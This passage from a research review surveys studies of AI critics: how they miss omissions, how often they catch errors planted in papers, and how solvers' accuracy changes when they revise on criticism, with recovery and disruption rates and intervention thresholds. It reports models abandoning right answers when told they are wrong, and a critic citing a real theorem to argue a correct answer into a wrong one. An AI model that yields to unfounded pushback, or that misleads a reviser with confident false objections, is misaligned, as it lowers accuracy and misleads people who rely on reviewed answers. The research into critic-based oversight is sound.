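A false statement gives the critic something to test, but to notice an omission, the critic has to work out what should be there and then look for it. The search has no obvious stopping point, and most of what a text leaves out does not matter.

Models can struggle to notice omissions even when they have the complete text to compare with. *AbsenceBench* (Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2025) gave models a poem and a copy with some lines removed and asked which lines were missing. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 4 Maverick and GPT-4.1 mini had F1 scores between about 30 and 74. When they had to find inserted foreign lines instead, all three scored nearly 99.5.

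Fu and colleagues suspect that models overlook missing lines because the attention mechanism, which lets a model draw on relevant words elsewhere in a text, has no words to draw on in a gap. Putting a marker wherever a line was missing raised scores by 35.7% on average. This fits their explanation, but the markers also showed where the gaps were. The models tested are from early 2025, and newer ones may do better.

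Fox and colleagues found that critics did better when they could check a note for each expected fact instead of searching for what was missing. In one method, a model lists the important facts in the transcript without seeing the note, then checks whether each fact is in the note. This caught 24.6% of notes with omissions, with a false-alarm rate of 2.7%. A model given the same procedure in a single long prompt, with enough room to reason, caught 36.9%, with a false-alarm rate of 6.2%. Both methods failed when the deleted fact was repeated elsewhere in the note.

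This remedy is possible because the transcript contains the facts to look for. A critic checking a proof usually has no such source, so it must work out what is missing.

It is less clear whether only models have this weakness. Fox and colleagues cite a study by Biro and colleagues (2025) in which physicians checked AI-drafted messages to patients and caught about a quarter to a third of both omissions and factual errors. The participants in *Critical or Compliant?* were much worse at catching omissions. The readers and tasks differed too much for either result to settle the question.

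### Errors planted in research papers

Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted ten errors in each of ten psychology papers. The first errors were too easy, so Litvak made subtler ones, partly by deleting text. For example, Litvak deleted the sentence that explained how one paper's main outcome was calculated.

GPT-5.5 caught 71 of the 100 errors, the most of any system, and the commercial tool Reviewer3 caught 30, the fewest. Together, the systems caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had removed the study's preregistration details and the authors' statement that they had reported all measures and exclusions. A careful reviewer would have asked about both, since selective reporting can make a chance result look real.

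Critics did much worse in a similar test in *ProReviewer* (Fang, Feng and Gurevych, 2026). The best system caught 27% of the errors planted in 115 AI papers. It was the researchers' own, and used an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained to review papers. Three systems that prompted a much larger open model, Qwen3.5-397B, caught 15% to 21%.

Differences between models could explain much of the gap, because Fang and colleagues tested no frontier model on these errors. Nguyen, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems*, planted errors in papers from eight fields and ran several models in several review systems. The share of planted errors caught ranged from 12% to 72%. GPT-5.5 caught 60% when it read each paper all at once, and 72% when it read passage by passage with a running summary of definitions and claims. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, a much cheaper model, caught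 15% and 33% under the same two conditions.

The errors also differed. Fang and colleagues used papers that Dycke and Gurevych (2025) had altered for *Automatic Reviewers Fail to Detect Faulty Reasoning in Research Papers*, inserting one error in each. These errors break the link between a paper's results and its claims. One changes a claim that a system beat certain earlier methods to a claim that it "outperforms all existing models". Another lowers a score in a table from 0.907 to 0.807. A critic may have to compare passages many pages apart to catch such an error. Litvak's errors were more varied and included faults in statistics and study design.

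Scoring also favoured Litvak's critics. Fang and colleagues counted an error as caught only if the finished review listed it as a weakness, and their system sometimes recorded an error in its notes but left it out of the review. Litvak counted an error as caught if any comment matched it, and GPT-5.5 made an average of 51 comments per paper. Neither study ran its critics on the other's papers, so how much each difference contributed is unknown.

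### How a high recall can mislead

Litvak did not measure false alarms. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers. If one comment matched each planted error it caught, the other 441 were about something else. Some of these probably identified real flaws in the original papers, while others may have been trivial or wrong, so GPT-5.5's precision could be anywhere from 14% to 100%. The 11 systems in Litvak's ranking made 3,641 comments, or about 364 per paper. To benefit from the pooled result, an author would have to sort through all of them, though many were presumably duplicates.

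Even the recall figure may overstate how many errors critics detect. A critic that asks every author whether the paper reports all the measures used in the study would be credited with catching a planted omission of that kind, even if it hadn't detected the omission. Running the critic on the unaltered paper would reveal this, because it would ask the same question.

Dycke and Gurevych made this comparison by collecting AI reviews of original papers and of versions with planted errors. As a further control, they included versions with harmless edits, such as British spelling or a different layout. If critics had responded to the planted errors, their reviews of the flawed versions should have been more negative and more concerned with soundness, but the researchers found no significant effect. They measured general features of a review, such as its score and tone, so a critic could have mentioned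 a planted error without affecting the result much. However, a critic that mentions an error without changing its overall judgement is of limited use to an editor who relies on the score.

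## What happens when a solver acts on the criticism

In many systems, the critique goes to the solver first, so whether the solution improves depends on the solver as well as the critic.

### Finding errors and fixing them

In early work on revision, the same model often served as both solver and critic. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) had models answer a question, review their answer, and then answer again in light of the review. GPT-4 got 95.5% of a set of school arithmetic problems right at first, 91.5% after one round of review and revision, and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one round on multiple-choice common-sense questions, where the wrong options often look relevant. The GPT-4 figures come from 200 problems, so the first drop is only eight answers. But after two rounds, all four models scored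 lower than they had at first on every set of questions they were given.

Earlier studies had reported gains from the same kind of revision. Huang and colleagues traced those gains to a rule that stopped revision once the answer was correct, which can only be applied by someone who already knows the answers. Under that rule, GPT-4 rose from 95.5% to 97.5% on the arithmetic problems because it could not change a right answer to a wrong one. On multiple-choice questions, the rule would also raise the score of a model that just keeps guessing.

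A month later, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested separately how well models find mistakes and how well they fix them. They collected 2,186 chains of reasoning by PaLM 2, a Google model, on simple tasks such as sorting words alphabetically. In one chain, the model was sorting four words and left out "hypochlorite" at the fourth step. Untrained people agreed almost perfectly on where the first mistake was. GPT-4, the best of five models, named the right step, or correctly reported no mistake, only 52.9% of the time.

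The researchers then gave a model the true location of the mistake and had it try again from there. Accuracy rose on all five tasks, and few correct answers became wrong. This suggested that the main difficulty was finding mistakes, and that a solver could correct them if it had a good enough critic. However, the locations were always accurate, so the experiment could not show what a solver does when a critic flags a correct step as wrong.

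More recent models have not clearly improved on the 2023 result. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) asked people and five models to reconsider their own answers with no new information. On multiple-choice maths questions, people's average score rose from 83% to 88%. Four of the models stayed level or got slightly worse, and DeepSeek-R1 went from 94.8% to 95.3%. In repeated runs, the researchers could not tell revising apart from answering again, except that Claude 3.5 Sonnet got slightly worse. When asked to guess the star rating of a film review, all five models moved further from the true rating on average. Most of these models date from 2024, but two from the GPT-5 series behaved similarly.

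Tao and colleagues explain this by arguing that a model cannot become less uncertain by rereading its own answer without new information from outside. That can't be the whole explanation, because the people had no new information either. When the researchers told the models which answers were wrong, some models recovered more answers than random reshuffling would have, and others fewer. So the ability to fix a known mistake, which Tyen and colleagues found on simple puzzles, seems to vary with the model and the task.

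### Scoring a critique by the revision it produces

One way to score a critique meant to improve a solution is to look at the revised solution. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025) built a test on this idea in *RealCritic*. They had found that verdicts were a poor guide to critique quality in an earlier test, CriticBench. When people reread its critiques, they judged almost a third of those with a correct verdict to be of low quality.

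In *RealCritic*, a model receives a question and another model's solution, writes a critique, and then writes a corrected solution. The critique earns credit if the corrected solution's final answer is right. About half of the 2,093 solutions were already right, so a model that changed nothing would score about 50%. A model that objects to every solution can gain credit by fixing wrong answers, but it risks changing right answers to wrong ones.

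OpenAI's o1-mini averaged 65.6% across eight sets of maths, science and general reasoning questions, compared with 61.0% for Mistral-Large and 55.1% for GPT-4o. On science questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, GPT-4o ended at 37.0%, well below what it would have scored by leaving every solution unchanged. When models reviewed their own solutions, five of the six lost between 1.8 and 5.1 points on average, while o1-mini gained 3.3. Part of that gain may reflect o1-mini's low starting score, since its first attempts at college maths scored 20.1% while the other models scored 40% to 46%.

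The main weakness of this method is that one model writes both the critique and the correction, so it could write a worthless critique, solve the problem from scratch and still get full marks. Tang and colleagues adjusted the prompt and added a check to discourage this, and the results suggest that the models did not simply ignore the solutions they were given. GPT-4o solved 94.9% of the school arithmetic problems unaided, but only 84.6% when it started from another model's solution. Four of the other five models also did worse on these problems as reviewers than as solvers. A flawed solution can evidently mislead the model reviewing it.

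To measure what the critique itself contributes, researchers have to keep the solver fixed and change only the critic.

### One solver and three critics

Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, ran this experiment on 100 olympiad problems with numerical answers, so that a program could mark them. The solver, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved each problem once and got 52 right. Three critics then reviewed the same 100 solutions without seeing the correct answers:

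- Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite itself
- GPT-OSS-20B, a mid-sized open model from OpenAI
- Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model that could solve almost none of the problems

Each critic either accepted the solution or rejected it with a written critique. After a rejection, the solver received its solution and the critique, then wrote one revision, which became the final answer.

| | Self-review | GPT-OSS-20B | Llama-3.1-8B |
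|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 85% | 56% | 4% |
| False-alarm rate | 35% | 2% | 0% |
| Solutions rejected | 59 | 28 | 2 |
| Wrong answer became right | 9 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer became a different wrong answer | 23 | 12 | 0 |
| Wrong answer stayed the same | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| Right answer became wrong | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Right answer stayed the same | 15 | 1 | 0 |
| Final accuracy | 58% | 64% | 52% |

Self-review had by far the highest recall, catching 41 of the 48 wrong answers against 27 for GPT-OSS, but it led to fewer repairs. It also rejected 18 of the 52 right answers, while GPT-OSS rejected one. About 69% of the solutions that self-review rejected were wrong, compared with 96% for GPT-OSS.

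With GPT-OSS as critic, 12 answers went from wrong to right and none went from right to wrong, which would be very unlikely by chance (p = 0.0005). With self-review, nine answers went from wrong to right and three from right to wrong, a split that could easily arise by chance (p = 0.146). The six-point difference in final accuracy between the two critics is not significant either (p = 0.238), so the experiment does not establish that GPT-OSS was the more useful one. The evidence that self-review raised more false alarms is much stronger. It rejected 17 right answers that GPT-OSS accepted, while GPT-OSS rejected none that self-review accepted.

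Llama's two rejections changed no answers, although its reviews doubled the tokens used per problem. Many of the reviews restated the solver's argument in polished language and declared it correct. In one case, Llama confirmed each stage of the calculation and approved an answer of 6, when the right answer was 133.

### How a correct 17 became a 7

Tanveer quotes one false rejection from self-review in which the solver followed the critic's suggestion. The problem concerned circles through points connected with a triangle, and the solver had correctly answered 17. The critic objected that the solution assumed 17 sets of three points always give 17 different circles. It then cited the nine-point circle theorem, a real theorem that one circle passes through nine special points of any triangle, and argued that the true number had to be smaller. The solver changed its answer to 7.

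Any three points not in a line lie on exactly one circle, but the objection begins with a reasonable question about whether two different sets of three might lie on the same one. The count of 17 fits a figure made of a triangle's three corners and the midpoints of its sides. There are 20 ways to choose three of those six points, and three of those choices lie along a side, leaving 17.

If that was the figure, the critic had cited a true theorem that did not support its conclusion. The nine-point circle passes through the three midpoints, but in a general triangle it misses all three corners, so it is just one of the 17 circles and does not change the count. Two of the circles would coincide only if a circle passed through four of the six points, which happens only in special triangles, such as isosceles or right-angled ones.

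A person who knows little geometry would find this critique hard to dismiss because it names a specific assumption and a real theorem. The critic responded similarly to a problem about placing bishops on a chessboard, asserting a general formula without justifying it. The formula gave 42, but the right answer was 38. Tanveer chose these examples for their clarity, so they do not indicate how common such critiques are.

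### What the experiment leaves open

The critics saw only the last 2,000 characters of each long solution, with a note that earlier steps were missing. Tanveer shortened the solutions and repeated the reviews for all three critics after a first run in which GPT-OSS kept hitting its provider's limit on tokens per minute and 29% of its reviews came back empty. A critic that sees only the end of an argument has to rely on the conclusion, and it may object to a gap that the missing text would have filled. This could partly explain the 35% false-alarm rate, although GPT-OSS worked from the same shortened solutions.

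Even after the change, 16% of GPT-OSS's reviews failed, and Tanveer counted them as acceptances. The paper points out that this can only have lowered the critic's recall. It can also only have lowered the false-alarm rate, so the true rate may be higher than the reported 2%. The shortening also affected Llama, which had returned mostly empty text when given full-length solutions. Its results reflect one prompt more than the model itself.

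The critics differed in several ways, so the experiment cannot show whether GPT-OSS raised fewer false alarms because it was better at mathematics or because it had not written the solutions. The experiment also used only one solver, one round of revision and one prompt.

Tanveer did not ask the solver to revise its answers without a critique, so some of the 12 repairs might have come from a second attempt alone. The study also did not compare review with spending the same number of tokens on more attempts. Each problem took about 3,500 tokens with GPT-OSS as critic and 668 with the solver alone, so the solver could have used the same total to produce about five solutions and take a majority vote. Voting did better than criticism in 2023 tests by Huang and colleagues, where copies of GPT-3.5 that criticised one another's answers reached 83.0% on school arithmetic with nine responses per problem,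 while a simple vote over nine independent answers reached 88.2%.

### When the revised answer is wrong as well

After GPT-OSS's critiques, Tanveer's solver changed 24 answers, and 12 of the new ones were wrong. After its own critiques, it changed 35, and 26 were wrong. *Detection Without Correction* (Nilayam, Ramanna and Tumbade, 2026) found a similar pattern in 14 combinations of model, test and method. The method was either a five-round debate between three copies of a model or a single model reviewing and revising its own answer. Across the combinations, between 53% and 94% of the changed answers were wrong.

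The researchers interpret this as a failure to correct errors that the models had detected. But their experiments had no separate critic, and a program counted every change of answer as a detected error, even when the model had abandoned a right answer. The researchers report that such cases made up under 2% of all changes, which is hard to reconcile with their results for GPT-4.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

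In that test of self-correction, GPT-4.1 changed about 22% of its answers, and about 34% of the new answers were right. Accuracy fell from 66.5% to 64.5%, whereas it would have risen by about seven points if nearly all the changed answers had been wrong to begin with. More than 40% of the changes must therefore have replaced a right answer with a wrong one. By the same arithmetic, when GPT-4.1 changed a wrong answer, the new one was right about 60% of the time. The range of 53% to 94% includes both right answers made wrong and wrong answers replaced with other wrong ones, so it overstates how often an attempt to fix a real error fails.

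Accuracy can rise even when most revised answers are wrong. When three copies of GPT-4.1 debated problems from AIME, an American maths competition, 84% of the changed answers were wrong, but accuracy still rose from 36.7% to 45.2%. Replacing one wrong answer with another doesn't lower the score on a test that marks only the final answer, and part of the gain probably came from taking a majority vote among the copies. Outside such tests, the replacement may still do harm if the new error is harder to spot or if a reader trusts the answer more because it has been reviewed.

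### A criticism with nothing in it

A solver may also change its answer because someone says it is wrong, with or without a reason. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026) tested this on an 8-billion-parameter model they had trained to predict the products of chemical reactions. After the model answered, they sent a follow-up message that did not depend on whether the answer was right. In one version, they neutrally asked the model to review its work and keep or change the answer. In another, they told it the answer was incorrect and asked it to work out where its reasoning had gone wrong.

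When told it was wrong, the model abandoned 22% to 32% of its right answers, depending on its stage of training, compared with 3% to 6% after the neutral request. It corrected only about 6% of its wrong answers. Telling the model that an evaluator had marked its answer wrong was about as harmful. A milder message, that there might be a problem, lowered accuracy by up to two points, and telling the model it was right raised accuracy slightly.

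The wording explains some of this. The neutral message allowed the model to keep its answer, while the other asked for the correct product, so following it meant changing something. Many revision prompts also require a change, including the one from Qi and colleagues, which tells the solver to address every issue the critic raised. The model also saw only its previous final answer, not the reasoning behind it, so it had little basis for defending that answer.

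Aneesh and colleagues tested one small model on one task, and their messages contained no chemistry. In Tanveer's experiment, where the critiques at least tried to give reasons, the solver corrected 12 of the 27 wrong answers that GPT-OSS had flagged. The models and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, and the chemistry model may not have known the right product. But its low rescue rate shows that telling a solver it is wrong, without saying why, does little when the solver has no better answer.

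### Feedback that helps

A critique can be useful even if the critic could not have solved the problem. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) had small models criticise larger ones, which then revised their answers. On IFEval, a test of following instructions, criticism from Phi-4-mini raised the accuracy of the larger Phi-4 from 61.6% to 72.1%. Criticism helped much less on difficult questions. Phi-4's accuracy on GPQA rose from 50.5% to 52.0%. On 60 AIME problems, criticism from Qwen3-1.7B, which could solve only 24 of them itself, raised the number Qwen3-8B solved from 43 to 45.

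The paper reports larger gains when the solver gets several attempts, such as a rise from 83.8% to 90.4% on GPQA with 16 attempts. These scores count a question as solved if any attempt is right, so a critique can make several right answers wrong without lowering the score, as long as one remains right.

Jin and colleagues tested how much the quality of a critique matters by reusing critiques across different attempts at the same question. With four attempts on GPQA, Phi-4 solved 74.8% of the questions without criticism. It solved 80.3% when each attempt received a critique that had earlier turned a wrong answer into a right one, if there was one. It solved 68.2% with critiques that had earlier turned a right answer into a wrong one, which shows that a misleading critique can be worse than none. The researchers needed the answer key to pick these critiques, so nobody could select the good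 ones this way in practice.

These results are fairly noisy. With only one attempt there is only one critique to choose from, so the "best" and "worst" conditions should score the same, but on IFEval they scored 73.8% and 68.3%. The ten-point gain on IFEval is larger than this 5.5-point gap, but the gains on GPQA and AIME are not. The experiment also has no condition in which the solver revises without a critique, and rereading the instructions might be enough to improve a score on IFEval.

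Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) did include that comparison in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*. They planted errors in 500 answers to difficult user requests, using four methods. One error removed the condition that limited a database deletion command to inactive accounts. A model then revised each answer, with or without a simulated user comment. The researchers also used 1,000 real conversations in which users had complained about an answer. The table shows how often the revision fixed the problem without and with feedback.

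| Revising model | Planted errors | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86% → 96% | 70% → 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 43% → 78% | 26% → 53% |

Feedback helped both models, but it helped the smaller one more because that model found far fewer of the problems by itself. A language model judged whether each problem had been fixed. Its judgments matched those of human annotators well on the planted errors (a kappa of 0.81) but poorly on the real conversations (0.24), so the figures in the last column are rough. The simulated comments all addressed planted errors, and the researchers checked 64 of the altered answers by hand and found that 92% were clearly flawed. The experiment therefore mainly shows the value of accurate feedback and does not establish what effect false complaints would have had.

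Someone who evaluates feedback by asking a model to compare the revised answers could easily conclude that the feedback was useless, even when it helped fix errors. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took the planted errors that Gemini 3 Flash had fixed only when it had feedback, and asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which of the two revisions was better. It chose the one that fixed the error 54.6% of the time, and 34% of the time on the real conversations.

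### Solvers that resist accurate feedback

Even with good feedback, solvers often fail to reach the right answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave the critic, GPT-4.1 mini, the correct answer and, where one existed, the full worked solution. The critic explained what was wrong with the solver's attempt, and a filter removed the final answer from the explanation. The solver then tried again, for up to ten rounds, with access to all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them.

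Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then levelled off. The researchers estimated how high it would have gone if the solvers had used all the sound feedback they received. Even the best solvers finished 15 to 25 points below that estimate on AIME problems and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options after being told their answers were wrong.

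The content of the feedback still made a large difference. Llama-4-Maverick eventually solved 73.3% of the 30 AIME problems with detailed explanations, compared with 46.6% when the feedback indicated only that its answer was wrong, a difference of eight problems.

Jiang and colleagues tested two versions of Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the solver and used another model, o4-mini, to classify the errors that remained after ten rounds. Depending on the test and the version, o4-mini attributed 63% to 100% of these errors to the solver's resistance to clear and accurate feedback, and most of the rest to faulty feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its labels. Neither high confidence in the first answer, familiarity with the topic, nor the number of reasoning steps explained the resistance. Different models got stuck on different questions. When the researchers sampled 25 new answers per round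 and discarded any the solver had already tried, accuracy improved but still fell short of the ceiling.

"Resistance" may be too narrow a word for some of these failures, because a solver can acknowledge an error in step four and still be unable to correct it. On a test of multiplication in hexadecimal, a number system with 16 digits, no solver scored above 20% even after ten rounds. That result looks more like a lack of skill than a rejection of the criticism.

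The design also could not show the opposite failure, in which a solver abandons a correct answer after criticism. Only wrong answers received feedback, so accuracy could not fall, and a solver that accepted all feedback would have looked ideal.

### How resistance can hide a bad critic

In Tanveer's experiment, the solver limited the damage by usually keeping its right answers when self-review rejected them. It changed only three of the 18 it had right, and all three became wrong. The critic had objected to more than a third of the right answers it saw, so counting only the spoiled answers, three in a hundred, can make it look safer than it was.

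Tanveer points out that if the solver had complied with all 18 false rejections, it would have ended up less accurate than with no critic. If all 18 answers had become wrong, its accuracy would have fallen from 52% before review to 43%, despite the nine repairs. Nine spoiled answers would have been enough to cancel the repairs. The same critiques could therefore raise one solver's accuracy and lower that of another that accepted more of the false rejections.

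The solver was more likely to act on criticism when its answer was wrong. It changed 32 of the 41 wrong answers that self-review rejected (78%), but only 17% of the right answers that self-review rejected. It may have reworked each problem and returned to its first answer when that answer held up. If so, the solver was helping to tell right answers from wrong ones, and judging the critic by final accuracy credits it with the solver's work. This is a particular problem for oversight, where the critic is meant to spare people from relying on the solver's own judgement.

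A solver that resists criticism can also make a good critic look bad. The feedback in Jiang and colleagues' study was mostly accurate, but a test that counted only repaired answers would have treated every correction the solver failed to carry out as the critic's failure. To separate the critic's quality from the solver's resistance, researchers have to report how often the solver accepts criticism separately for right and wrong solutions, as Tanveer's counts allow, or give the same critiques to several solvers that differ in how readily they change their answers.

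The distinction also matters for attempts to make solvers more receptive. Jiang and colleagues suggest training solvers to take in feedback better, which makes sense if the feedback is nearly always right. With a critic like Tanveer's self-reviewer, the same training could remove the protection that kept 15 right answers intact. Training for other purposes can also change how receptive a solver is. The first version of the chemistry model lost 13% of its accuracy when Aneesh and colleagues told it that its answers were wrong. After two more rounds of training, meant only to improve its reaction predictions, it lost 22%. A team that had tested its critic only with the earlier version would not have known that the same critic's false alarms now did more harm.

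## When acting on criticism raises or lowers accuracy

Acting on criticism raises a solver's accuracy if the solver corrects more answers than it spoils. This depends partly on how often the solver was wrong to begin with, because when a solver is nearly always right, most of the answers it could change are already correct.

### Recoveries and disruptions

Suppose a solver attempts the same N tasks with and without a critic. Each task falls into one of four groups.

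| | Wrong with the critic | Right with the critic |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong without the critic** | A | C (recoveries) |
| **Right without the critic** | B (disruptions) | D |

Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026), in *The Intervention Paradox*, define three rates from this table:

- the failure rate without the critic, p = (A + C) / N
- the recovery rate, r = C / (A + C), which is the share of failures that become successes
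- the disruption rate, d = B / (B + D), which is the share of successes that become failures

Accuracy changes by (C − B) / N, which is the same as

p·r − (1 − p)·d.

Acting on criticism raises accuracy only if p > d / (r + d), where p is the fraction of answers the solver gets wrong, r is the fraction of those wrong answers that revision corrects, and d is the fraction of right answers that revision makes wrong. A solver whose error rate is below this threshold is more accurate without the critic.

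The next table applies the formula to Tanveer's olympiad problems, where the solver got 48 of 100 wrong. The last row shows the hypothetical case in which the solver acts on all 18 of self-review's false rejections.

| Critic | r | d | Threshold | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 12/48 = 25% | 0/52 = 0% | 0% | +12 points |
| Self-review | 9/48 = 19% | 3/52 = 6% | 24% | +6 points |
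| Self-review, fully obeyed | 9/48 = 19% | 18/52 = 35% | 65% | −9 points |

In the last row, the solver's 48% failure rate is below the threshold, so criticism lowers its accuracy.

GPT-OSS has a threshold of zero because it led to no disruptions among 52 right answers, but that sample is too small to rule them out. If its true disruption rate were 5.6%, an experiment of this size would still show none about one time in twenty. The threshold would then be 18%, and the critic would lower the accuracy of a solver that was wrong only 10% of the time.

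The recovery rate r and the disruption rate d each depend on both the critic and the solver. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) separates their contributions. The recovery rate is the critic's recall times the share of flagged wrong answers that the solver repairs, and the disruption rate is the critic's false-alarm rate times the share of flagged correct answers that the solver makes wrong. The solver repaired 44% of the wrong answers that GPT-OSS flagged but only 22% of those that self-review flagged, so GPT-OSS had the higher recovery rate despite its lower recall.

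If r and d stay about the same, criticism should do more harm on easy questions, where p is low. *MatSciBench* (2025) reports this pattern for five models that reviewed their own answers to materials science questions. The models improved 233 answers and worsened 342. Accuracy fell by 2.6% on easy questions, 1.8% on medium ones and 1.1% on hard ones.

*A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* (2025) treats the two rates as constant from round to round. Each round of revision then lowers the failure rate if it is above the threshold, d / (r + d), and raises it if it is below, so the failure rate settles at the threshold. Self-review with Tanveer's solver would level off at about 76% accuracy, and a solver that started above 76% would get worse. In practice the rates probably change, because the errors that survive the first round are likely to be harder to fix.

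### An accurate predictor that did harm

Vasudev and colleagues tested a critic on agents, which are models that work through a task in steps, such as searching for information or running code. They trained Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model, to predict from an agent's steps whether it would fail. On tasks the critic had not seen, its AUROC was 0.94. This means it would give a randomly chosen failing example a higher risk score than a randomly chosen successful one 94% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing.

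The critic estimated the chance of failure rather than writing a critique. When its estimate exceeded 60%, the system either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning to reconsider. The researchers tested both responses with and without a correction for overconfident scores, making four versions. The table shows each agent's percentage success rate without the critic, then the range across the four versions.

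| Agent | HotPotQA (questions that combine several facts) | GAIA (general assistant tasks) | ALFWorld (simulated household tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 → 49.7 to 54.7 | 18.9 → 8.9 to 14.5 | 5.8 → 6.9 to 8.6 |
| GLM-4.7 | 70.3 → 66.7 to 70.3 | 34.4 → 23.3 to 31.1 | 14.7 → 13.4 to 15.8 |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 → 34.7 to 38.5 | 46.7 → 12.2 to 16.7 | 16.1 → 15.3 to 16.6 |

On HotPotQA, MiniMax lost about 26 points even with the least harmful version, while GLM lost 0 to 3.6 points. The only clear gain was 2.8 points for Qwen on household tasks, which it nearly always failed. The researchers treat that gain as directional evidence because their test could reliably detect only differences of about 4 points or more.

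All the disruptions analysed began with an agent that would have answered correctly within its first two steps. When asked for a Cantonese slang term for Westerners, Qwen immediately had the right answer, "gweilo", but after three interventions it gave Chinese characters instead of the English spelling. MiniMax often used up its steps without answering, and its share of unanswered questions rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

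The researchers conclude that the agent's response to interruption matters more than the critic's accuracy. False alarms seem to have mattered too. In one of their runs of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen alone got 58 right and 42 wrong, but the critic intervened at least three times on 78, so at least 36 of those were questions Qwen got right alone. A high AUROC does not rule out this many false alarms, because it measures how well the critic ranks cases, not how many sound ones score above the chosen cutoff.

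Qwen scored 57% on HotPotQA without interruptions. It scored 51% when the critic interrupted it, or 54% with a stricter cutoff, and 49% when it was interrupted at random moments about as often as the critic did. The critic's choice of when to interrupt therefore raised accuracy by only a few points, less than the interruptions themselves lowered it.

### The 50-task pilot

Since r and d vary so much between agents, Vasudev and colleagues recommend measuring them on 50 to 100 tasks before using a critic. In their household-task pilot with Qwen, r was about 12% and d about 56%. The threshold was therefore 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or about 82%. Qwen failed 89% of the time, so the formula predicted a gain:

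0.893 × 0.12 − 0.107 × 0.56 ≈ 0.047, or 4.7 points.

In the full test on 202 tasks, all four versions improved, as the pilot predicted, but by only 1.1 to 2.8 points. With Qwen's 94% failure rate on those tasks, the pilot's rates would have implied a gain of about 8 points.

A pilot of 50 tasks cannot measure the disruption rate well when successes are rare. The reported percentages are consistent with three runs of those tasks that produced 16 recoveries, and 9 disruptions among only 16 successes. A split of 16 to 9 could easily arise by chance. The pilot is much more useful for detecting a large drop in accuracy. A drop of 26 percentage points would mean about 13 more failures in 50 tasks, which a team would notice before release.

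Luck can also inflate both rates. If an agent succeeds at random on 10.7% of attempts, a critic with no effect will appear to have a recovery rate of 10.7% and a disruption rate of 89.3%. These rates cancel out in the formula, but they don't measure the critic's effect. Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, avoided this problem by saving an agent's state partway through a household task and continuing from it twice, with the randomness in the model's choices turned off. In one continuation, the agent took an extra look at its surroundings. Over 106 tasks, the extra look rescued 2 and spoiled 6 when the agent's information was correct, and rescued 17 and spoiled 10 when it was out of date.

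### Predicting failure and predicting benefit

A critic that accurately predicts failure can still be a poor guide to when to intervene, because some failing runs cannot be rescued. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) replayed household tasks to the same point and tried each available action. Where the predicted risk of failure was above 70%, handing the task to an expert was best in 46% of cases and giving up was best in 48%, and the risk score could not be used to distinguish between them.

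They then trained a controller on the results of intervening, not just on whether the agent failed. On 300 new tasks, with GPT-5.4 taking over when called, the agent succeeded 45% of the time and handed over 35% of the tasks. With a rule based on predicted failure, it handed over more tasks (48%) but succeeded less often (37%). This training needs an environment that researchers can rewind, which is easy in a simulated kitchen but much harder in most real work.

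### The ceiling for a perfect critic

A perfect predictor would interrupt only the runs that were going to fail, so it would disrupt no successful ones. The gain would then be p·r, the failure rate times the share of failures rescued. Vasudev and colleagues estimated this maximum gain on HotPotQA at 7.7 points for Qwen, 4.7 for GLM and 4.0 for MiniMax. Qwen failed 43% of the time, so a 7.7-point gain implies that the intervention rescued only about 18% of failures. Better prediction cannot raise that share, though a more useful intervention might.

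The alternative to interrupting an agent is to let it finish two attempts and choose the better one. Perfect choices would gain 11.0 points for Qwen and MiniMax and 6.7 for GLM. A poor critic would also do less harm this way. Picking between two attempts at random leaves expected accuracy unchanged, whereas interrupting Qwen at random on a fifth of its steps cut its accuracy from 57% to 48%.

A second attempt requires a full extra run, and a real critic has to recognise the better attempt. The researchers tested their critic on questions where one attempt was right and the other wrong. It picked the right attempt in 7 of 11 cases for GLM and 2 of 8 for Qwen, but these samples are too small to tell whether it did better than chance.

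### Random errors and consistent misdirection

In *The Critic Can Hurt*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a system that has eight tries to find a good way to build a prediction model for a dataset, choosing from 96 options and always keeping its best attempt so far. After each try, a language model reads the scores, comments on them and names the next option. The researchers compared the final result with that of picking options at random, using AUC (also called AUROC).

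With Llama-3.1-8B as critic, the search did worse than random picking on seven of eight datasets. The typical loss was about 0.03, and in the worst case AUC fell from 0.93 to 0.68. Even ideal guidance beat random picking by only about 0.005.

To see which errors did the damage, the researchers replaced choices made by a reliable search rule with either random options or the worst available ones. When they replaced every choice, the loss was at most 0.005 with random options and between 0.02 and 0.09 with the worst ones. The loss from the worst options stayed below 0.01 until they made up at least 60% of the choices. A random mistake wastes one try, and the system keeps the best result it already has, but consistently bad advice can use up all the tries before the search reaches a good option.

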